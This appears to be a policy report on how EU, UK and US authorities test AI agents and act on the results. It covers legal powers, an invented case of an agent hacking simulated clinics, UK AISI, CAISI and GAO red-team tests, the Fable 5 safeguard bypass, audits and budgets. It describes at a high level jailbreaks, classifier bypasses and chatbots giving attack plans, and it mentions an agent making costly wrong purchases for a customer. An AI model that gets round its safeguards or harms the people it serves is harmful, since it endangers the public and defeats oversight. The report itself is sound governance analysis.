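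Some measures would be much easier to carry out than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop serving customers in the EU within hours. But once thousands of people have downloaded an open model's weights, the company has no practical way to get the weights back. Testing an open model is therefore much more useful before release, but that is also when the Commission's right to demand access is least certain.

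During a structured dialogue under Article 93, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to settle by committing to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. A contractor can then repeat its test to see whether the provider's changes work.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, according to a recital on the documentation site Springlex. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Before imposing the measure, it must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

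Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million could pay up to €15 million, since 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, mishandles a request for information, refuses access to its model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. A dangerous test result is not itself grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to connect it to a breach, such as a failure to assess the risk properly.

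The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it, and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine, which is a long time for a product that may be obsolete within a year. A new request for information or access restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

The implementing rules also let the Commission act urgently if there is a risk of serious damage. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. A contractor's report could matter most at this stage, because the Commission might have little other evidence.

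The Commission's power to keep a model off the market may not survive a court challenge. Parliament and member state governments authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A provider could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is too important to create through such rules, and that Article 93 already sets out when the Commission can restrict a model. This argument appears to be untested.

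### Which authority supervises an agent

The AI Act regulates AI models and systems but has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count when the Commission decides whether it poses a systemic risk. The Commission had published this view by May 2026, when the law firm ECIJA reported it, and still calls its thinking on agents "preliminary".

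The AI Office supervises the model in every case, but responsibility for the rest of the agent depends on who built it and where people use it. The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026, rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to divide responsibility this way. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the new arrangement to 2 August 2026.

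| Agent | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the system |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| An agent that a software firm builds on another company's model | AI Office | National authority |
| An agent inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | AI Office |
| A developer's own agent, used as a safety component of a power grid | AI Office | National authority |
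| An agent that an EU institution uses | AI Office | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, treats companies in the same group as one developer, so a company can't change its supervisor by having a subsidiary build the agent. The exceptions cover agents in products such as medical devices, and some systems used in courts, policing and finance, as well as critical infrastructure. A customer, such as a clinic, that uses an agent under its own authority normally answers to a national authority, even if the AI Office supervises the agent's developer.

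If a national authority suspects a problem with an agent that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is a long time if the agent is already attacking other computers, though the Office can answer sooner.

The AI Office has some stronger powers over systems than over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The articles on models contain no similar power to inspect premises. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and recover the cost of its enforcement work from a company that has broken the rules, which might include the cost of a contractor's tests.

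When the same company makes the model and the agent, the AI Office could plausibly investigate the agent and find information relevant to a case about the model. The Office may use that information only for the purposes of the AI Act, but both cases come under that Act. The company might object that the Office was getting around the limits on model investigations.

For now, the Office has fairly little to enforce against most agents under the rules for systems. Those rules ban harmful manipulation and usually require agents that deal with people to disclose that they are AI. The AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the Commission's guidance on disclosure uses agents as an example. The more demanding rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

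When those rules take effect, some high-risk systems will need approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The Omnibus lists the technologies for which these bodies can seek authorisation, including "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. A body that checks image-recognition software may therefore need separate authorisation to assess agents, although agents still have no legal category of their own.

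### A private test that finds a dangerous agent

An invented case shows how the evidence could hold up at each stage. A developer called Alder sells an office agent built on its own model. The Commission's contractor for cyber risks has a private set of 150 simulated clinics, and when it tests the public product on them, the agent breaks into 12. This 8% success rate, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 13%, is clearly above the 2% threshold the workshops set.

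The AI Office first checks the report by reading the transcripts to make sure that the agent did not exploit a fault in the test. It then sends Alder a request for information. Alder replies that the agent succeeded less than 1% of the time in Alder's own tests, which used a different network and stopped each attempt after an hour.

The Office can't tell from this who is right, so it consults the AI Board and opens an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission appoints an expert who had no part in the first test. Repeating the test with the same faulty network would only repeat any error, so the expert builds new networks and tests three versions of the agent:

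| Version | Successful break-ins out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Alder's product as customers use it | 9 (6%) |
| Alder's scaffold with the model's safeguards off | 33 (22%) |
| The expert's own scaffold with the safeguards off | 36 (24%) |

The second and third results are similar, so the danger probably comes mainly from the model. Other companies' agents built on the same model could have the same problem, and a measure aimed at the model makes sense. If the expert's scaffold had scored only 2%, Alder's scaffold would be the more likely cause, and the Office would have a better case under the rules for systems.

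The answer would affect more people if another firm had written the scaffold. If a Dutch software company had built the agent on Alder's model, a Dutch authority would supervise the system. Restricting the model because of a fault in the Dutch software would harm Alder's other customers without fixing the software. The Dutch authority and the one supervising Alder's model would have to share the evidence, and if a contractor had tested only one scaffold, they couldn't tell from its report which of them should act.

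Alder argues, correctly, that the 2% limit has no legal force. The Commission can request a risk-reducing measure only if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level. The 2% figure also assumed that a criminal could easily try 100 clinics. Alder can challenge that assumption, and the Commission has to defend it with evidence about real criminals and clinics.

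Alder's own promises may be a bigger problem. Companies that sign the Code of Practice set out how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. If Alder had written that it would not release an agent that could break into small networks more than 1% of the time, the Commission could use that standard against it. The Code is voluntary, so breaking the promise wouldn't automatically break the law, but Alder would struggle to explain why a risk it once called unacceptable was now harmless.

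Alder also asks to see the imitation clinics used in the secret test. If the Commission is considering a measure but not a fine, the implementing rules give Alder no specific right to inspect the file. It would have to rely on its right to know the Commission's exact grounds and on the general right to see one's own file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This is odd, since losing the European market could cost Alder more than a fine.

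The rules are more detailed if the Commission seeks a fine. After it sends preliminary findings, Alder gets the documents mentioned in them, with confidential parts blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom Alder hires can normally see the full documents, perhaps only on the Commission's premises, but can't pass them on to Alder. This seems a good compromise, because an expert could notice that a broken password check had made the clinics too easy to enter, without giving Alder the test to practise on.

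But Alder's experts might not see the test itself. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever submitted it. It can also keep its internal documents out of the file. The rules don't specify whether a test that a contractor wrote for the Commission is an internal document. If the Commission withheld all the tasks, Alder could fairly complain that nobody on its side had checked the evidence against it.

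The contractor can reduce this problem years earlier by making several equivalent versions of the test. The Commission can then disclose the version used against Alder and keep the others secret. The extra versions would cost far less than losing the case.

The Commission can consider other measures before a ban. In the structured dialogue, Alder offers to detect attacks on outside networks and to check the identity of customers who want to test their own security. The expert repeats the test on the changed product, and the agent fails all 150 times. This is encouraging, but 150 attempts are too few to show that the agent's success rate is well below the 2% threshold. The Commission could accept the changes as binding commitments and order another test after six months.

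If Alder refuses to make changes, the Commission can ask it to restrict the model. The Commission must be able to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. Denying anonymous customers access to the agent, for example, might reduce the danger almost as much as a ban while disrupting legitimate users much less.

Alder normally has two months to ask the General Court, which hears most companies' cases against the Commission, to cancel the measure. The threat of a fine makes the measure look like a final decision, though the Commission might argue that a "request" isn't one. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

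Judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, that they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusion. The expert's records could therefore matter as much as the 6% result, because Alder's lawyers would probably look for test runs that the expert left out, an undisclosed link to a competitor, or a difference between the version tested and the version on sale.

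The court could find that the test was sound and still cancel the measure, for instance because the Commission had not given Alder enough time to reply. If the Commission had also imposed a fine, the court could cancel, reduce or increase it. Such cases often take more than a year, by which time Alder may have replaced the model. The Commission and its contractors would still learn from the judgment what kind of evidence they need next time.

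### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers over model providers in late August, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is perhaps more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the process from their side. The Office may also have sent requests on more than one day.

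Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, the Commission asked more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data how they were complying with copyright rules. Arab 48 instead reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and seems more plausible, because relatively few companies make models subject to the Act's safety duties.

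The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, though it can't give a false answer. Mondaq, however, describes requests to model providers as legally binding, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with them, so a company would be unwise to ignore the letter because of its title.

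These requests for information give the AI Office a first set of answers about how companies choose their evaluators and what those evaluators can see. The office can compare those answers with its contractors' results. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

**By December 2026, no Commission decision based on a commissioned evaluation appeared to be public, whether a restriction, a binding commitment or a fine.** The Commission may have begun evaluations without announcing them. The two contractors known to have won parts of the tender had been at work for less than a year.

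The Commission has also investigated an AI product under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material involving its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Images that people have already shared can be direct evidence of harm without a laboratory test, but the Commission will often need such a test to show that an agent is dangerous before it has attacked anyone.

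Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects regulators to issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as they did under earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. That seems right for a developer that depends on one leading model, and it makes the quality of the evidence behind an order especially important.

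### Expert reports that shaped the Commission's guidelines

Outside experts have had a clearer influence on the Commission's general guidance than on individual cases. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre coordinated an international pool of experts to work out how to classify general-purpose models and recognise systemic risk. It published six of their reports in October 2025. The work had already informed the Commission's guidelines on which companies have duties under the Act.

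The reports cover training compute, what makes a model general-purpose, when a modified model counts as new, how to identify high-impact capabilities, how widely people use a model, and how far safety benchmarks can help assess systemic risk. These questions come before any test of a particular agent. For example, if a company isn't the model's provider, the Commission can't hold it to a provider's duties, even if a test result is alarming.

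The treatment of modified models matters a lot for agents, because companies often train an existing model further to make it better with certain tools. One of the reports proposes deciding whether the result is a new model by looking at changes in its behaviour. The Commission's guidelines instead rely mainly on computing. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

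The computing rule is easier to apply because a company can check it without running tests. But it can miss a small amount of training that makes a model much more dangerous. A firm that turned a cautious model into a skilled hacking agent using 1% of the original training compute would normally stay below the limit. The original provider might not know about the change, and the firm's duties would come mainly from the rules for AI systems. A behavioural test would catch this case, but companies would need to agree on which behaviours to measure and how much they must change before the model counts as new.

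The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses who inside a company should oversee, manage and monitor a systemic risk, and who should check that the controls work. Its checklist for providers isn't binding, but it could help the AI Office decide whom to question when a company's account of its agent doesn't match a contractor's result.

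## How test results are used in the United Kingdom and the United States

UK AISI and CAISI can't order a company to change a model or take it off the market. Even a careful evaluation may change nothing unless the developer fixes the problems testers find or someone with more power acts on a warning.

### Two British evaluations

UK AISI helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has more protections. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these protections.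 None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

Anthropic combined all the testers' results, so readers can't tell what UK AISI found or how much of the testing it did. There is better evidence for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that UK AISI and CAISI tested several versions of the models' classifiers and found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. It makes sense to keep working jailbreaks secret, but UK AISI could publish how many weaknesses it reported and how many the developer fixed before release.

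UK AISI's work gave the British government early knowledge of Fable 5 but no say in whether British customers could use it. Three days after the release, a US order led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, noted that this affected customers in Britain as well as America, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). He raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

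In December 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the simulated Zero Energy network on every run. The result led to a public warning, and an official at the National Cyber Security Centre explained what it did and didn't mean for real companies. A public warning is probably the best use of such a finding in a country without powers over AI models, because companies can repair their own networks without waiting for the developer. OpenAI remained free to decide whether and how to change the model.

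### CAISI's agreements and published tests

CAISI also relies on developers' consent. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships and reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems.

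One aim of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can still release a model after a bad result from CAISI. NIST reports the number of evaluations but not how many led to a change.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on rented cloud hardware. It didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download the model's weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's tests included some for which DeepSeek hadn't reported results and a private one on software engineering.

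CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds for GPT-5.5 are about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power 2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

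CAISI, an American agency, has an interest in showing that American models are ahead. It reduced the risk of bias by choosing its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model properly. Such a report has no legal force, but a bank can use it when choosing a model.

CAISI may no longer be able to publish such reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause publication while the government implemented a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that CAISI's public work on security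 flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing its research in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or withhold findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. Some of the centre's work may still be published through UK AISI, which listed the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 among its own posts.

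### Standards for agents

CAISI can also influence agents by helping to write standards. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents. An AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. According to NIST, it supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a clinic needs to know whether a request to cancel an appointment comes from the patient's agent or an impostor.

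Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents that agents create new security threats and that these threats are holding back the use of agents. Respondents thought ordinary cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They suggested that the government could offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

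These standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators can effectively require companies to follow them. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative could influence what buyers require, how they check suppliers, and perhaps what regulators expect in the industries they oversee. For example, if a hospital group required its suppliers to meet a CAISI standard for agents, a software company that ignored the standard would lose the contract, even though it had broken no law.

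Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book flights. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, so an agent could pass after buying three wrong tickets and cancelling them at the customer's expense. A standard that required developers to record every step would let testers find such mistakes.

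### Whether federal restrictions rested on government tests

The executive order behind CAISI's reported publishing pause, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dates from 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

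Ten days later, well before that deadline, the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by another route. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused.

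That evening the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The company says the order contained no specific details of the security concern.

The public record suggests that Amazon's report triggered this decision, and does not show that a government evaluation was the basis for it. Officials may have run their own classified tests, but they had less than a day between Amazon's call and the order. Government testers had examined the safeguards before launch as part of an effort that, according to Anthropic, found them stronger than those of any earlier model.

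The dispute was about what Amazon had shown. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received the report from Anthropic, told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same problem to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could solve it.

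If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covers only what Amazon demonstrated. A more determined attacker might have got more from the same technique. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

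A government evaluator could have helped settle this quickly by running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and several weaker models, then trying harder tasks. Officials who feared an immediate attack could reasonably have restricted the model before testing it, but they could still have told Anthropic exactly what worried them and what test result would end the restriction.

Testing played a clearer part in restoring access. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published a report of this work, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

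On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the decision relied on Anthropic's promises to report risks and coordinate future releases, and on an updated evaluation of "diversion risk". In export control, this normally means the risk that a product will reach people who shouldn't have it, so evaluating it doesn't necessarily involve testing the model.

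Two other federal actions in 2026 have no clear link to a government test. According to Bove, the Defense Department called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but the basis for that request isn't public.

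One person familiar with the Fable 5 case described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would be afraid to release a powerful model without White House approval. An official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. The government can still stop a release under other laws, such as export controls, without violating the order.

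The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that agency cuts, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI. The Fable 5 case supports at least the concern about outside interests, since calls from a few companies seem to have outweighed weeks of testing.

### Tests without the companies' permission

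The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the commercially available versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. Its investigators asked two of the products for help with a bomb attack and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four resisted to some extent, for example by refusing requests or suspending the account. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

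According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. But the GAO ran only one test per product, and its investigators supplemented the plans with their own experience and outside sources. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few results to be statistically significant or to compare the companies.

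The GAO kept its prompts secret and didn't identify which product gave which answers. Companies don't have to act on its report, which has been public since 18 November. However, Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks. The GAO didn't depend on a developer for access or permission to publish, which is an advantage over CAISI. But it could test only what customers can buy, so it learned nothing about unreleased models.

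### Audits that the developer pays for

Some American proposals leave most of the checking to auditors whom the developers pay. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. This arrangement is firmer than CAISI's because a company can't decline. Still, a developer that releases a model every three months could release four between audits.

An audit may check only a developer's records, without repeating any tests. Suppose a developer promises to test its agent against a simulated company network before each release. An auditor can read the records and confirm that the test took place. But if a poor scaffold made the agent succeed in 2% of attempts instead of 20%, the records could still look in order. To discover the mistake, the auditor would have to run the agent again with a better scaffold. Audit rules therefore need to require some repeat testing and to cover the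 agent's tools and permissions as well as the model.

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed a voluntary system in which the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would help developers defend themselves in injury lawsuits. An agent could plausibly qualify as an application, so a certifier could examine the whole product. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier and then use its certificate in court.

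AB 1405, also from California, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, according to its 2025 text. It would also have let people report auditors' misconduct. The registry would have made it easier to identify auditors with a bad record, but an agent would have needed an audit only if another law required one.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less legal force because it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. A company could presumably hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept its promise.

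| | Test that a public body runs or commissions | Audit that the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | The public pays for staff, contractors and often computing | Low, though the state still has to check the auditors |
| Access | UK AISI and CAISI need consent; the European Commission can demand access | A law can require it; otherwise the developer decides |
| Independence | No need for the developer's money, but a risk of political pressure | The auditor may want the developer to hire it again |
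| Publication | The government usually decides, within its agreements with the company | Depends on the law or on the auditor's contract |
| Legal effect | None by itself; in the EU it can support a restriction or fine | A company that skips a compulsory audit can break the law; skipping one under the accord has no legal penalty |

Audits paid for by developers seem best for routine checks, such as whether a company did the tests it promised, because a small public institute can't inspect every company's records each year. Public bodies should keep the tests that need classified knowledge, since an auditor may never see the intelligence that makes a particular attack worrying. They should also repeat some of the audit work to see whether the auditors missed anything.

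### For and against voluntary cooperation

Companies share more when they expect the tester to help them. CAISI has received unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which the GAO could not have bought. OpenAI also cooperated quickly, fixing the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and significant computing power.

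Under a voluntary system, a developer can refuse a government's request. Anthropic refused when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5, and access returned only after a compulsory order and more than two weeks of negotiation. The company may have been right about the risk, but a voluntary system would have let it refuse even if it had been wrong.

Access is also only as secure as the agreement that grants it. If a company decided that a test was too expensive or embarrassing, it could impose the same limits on CAISI that OpenAI reportedly imposed on Apollo Research. CAISI's agreements have also already changed to fit a new administration's priorities, so a later administration could drop tests that the current one considers important.

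The government's behaviour can damage cooperation too. Anthropic gave officials early access and advance notice, yet its newest models were shut down three days after launch. The Commerce Department has kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises, according to Cybersecurity News. That threat may persuade companies to share more before a release, but it may also make them slower to report a jailbreak in their own models if they think the report could lead to another shutdown.

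Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much extra ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. A shared scale would make the next dispute easier to follow, but the companies that helped write it would benefit from low scores. CAISI could score serious cases itself and publish its reasons, if the White House lets it publish again.

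## Whether public bodies can keep up: staff, money and time

Legal powers and good test methods are of little use to a regulator that lacks the people and money to apply them before a model is out of date. Official figures on staff and budgets are incomplete, but they show that these teams are small relative to their work.

### Staff and budgets

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave these figures when a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Most staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, though the wording leaves it unclear whether this refers to the whole Office or only the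 safety unit. If it refers only to the unit, at least 21 people there are technical. They don't all test models, because some have to read companies' safety reports and prepare cases.

Virkkunen gave no budget figure. The Office is part of a larger Commission department, so its salaries and contracts can come from different budgets. It also gets help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

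In 2025, UK AISI said it had about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The clearest official figure for CAISI comes from the 2024 budget, in which Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor.

| Body | Staff | Money | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit | No separate budget found | Everyone in the Office, including people who promote the use of AI |
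| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | Research and grants as well as tests |
| CAISI | No official count found | Up to $10 million (2024) | A ceiling for one year, before the body changed its name and priorities |

These figures measure different things, but the gap between the British and European sums is too large to be explained by that alone. The Commission's six-lot tender is worth €9.33 million over three years, which is less than two months of UK AISI's funding. If an experienced specialist costs €150,000 a year, the tender would pay for about 21 people over that period, with nothing left for computing.

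The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that the Office will have about 40 openings during 2027 for contract staff to enforce the AI Act. The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if it doesn't get the funding. The openings are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, and only some of the recruits will join the Office's safety unit, with the rest going to its regulation unit.

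For the technical posts, the Office is looking for people who can evaluate models, study their inner workings, assess hacking abilities, protect model weights, run computing infrastructure or forecast the development of AI. It also wants specialists in each of the risks in the tender. The list shows which skills the Office wants more of, not necessarily which it lacks, and is so broad that it gives little idea of the Office's priorities. The most telling entry may be procurement and contract management, in the operations profile, because somebody has to supervise six contracts at once and engineers who do that have less time to test models.

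The terms will make some of these people hard to find and keep. Candidates must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the British and American evaluators who have done this work. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. A tester who joins in January 2027 and leaves after a year will be gone before the current outside contracts end. Even if all 40 recruits stayed for the full six years, the Office would have to replace an average of about seven a year.

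### What a test costs

UK AISI paid $168 in computing for a typical run of its Zero Energy hacking test, and a regulator that wants good evidence about several models needs many runs. If the AI Office tested ten models in three versions each, as in the Alder example, with 150 attempts per version, the 4,500 runs would cost $756,000. Lot 2, which covers cyber offence, has about €667,000 a year for everything, so the computing alone would use up roughly the whole amount.

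The Office could save money by screening the products first. It might make ten attempts on each, for $16,800, and then run the full set of tests on the two worst performers, for $151,200. The total of $168,000 is less than a quarter of the original bill. Screening is good at finding agents that often succeed, but ten attempts would miss an agent with a 2% success rate about 82% of the time.

Runs have also become longer. In the joint exercise of July 2025, the testers normally stopped an agent at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million on Zero Energy, about 29 times as many. At the same price per token, a run at the old limit would cost less than $6. Token prices may fall, but a regulator that bases its computing budget on last year's tests will probably run out of money or stop the agents it tests too early.

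When an evaluator uses a test only a few times, labour is likely to cost more than computing. UK AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy network. If four engineers worked on it full-time at €150,000 each per year, their labour would have cost €250,000, roughly ten times the cost of computing for 150 attempts. Lot 2's budget would cover two such networks a year and leave €167,000 for computing, workshops, reports and everything else in the contract.

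### A three-year contract and faster agents

The Commission announced the tender in April 2025, closed bidding in August and had its first publicly known winner in February 2026, about ten months after the announcement. The two contracts with known winners run for about three years.

Agents improved a lot in that time. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites UK AISI research which found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has been doubling over months rather than years. If the length doubled every four months throughout, a little faster than UK AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, agents could handle tasks almost six times as long by the time the work started. Over a 36-month contract, the length would double nine more times, a 512-fold increase.

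| If task length doubles every | Doublings in 36 months | Tasks at the end are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 512 |
| 4.7 months | 7.7 | About 200 |
| 8 months | 4.5 | About 23 |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 |

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the trend will last, and a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over three years. UK AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months as recently as November 2025. An agent that can handle tasks 512 times as long would not be 512 times as dangerous, because the harm also depends on its safeguards, its users and the defences it meets.

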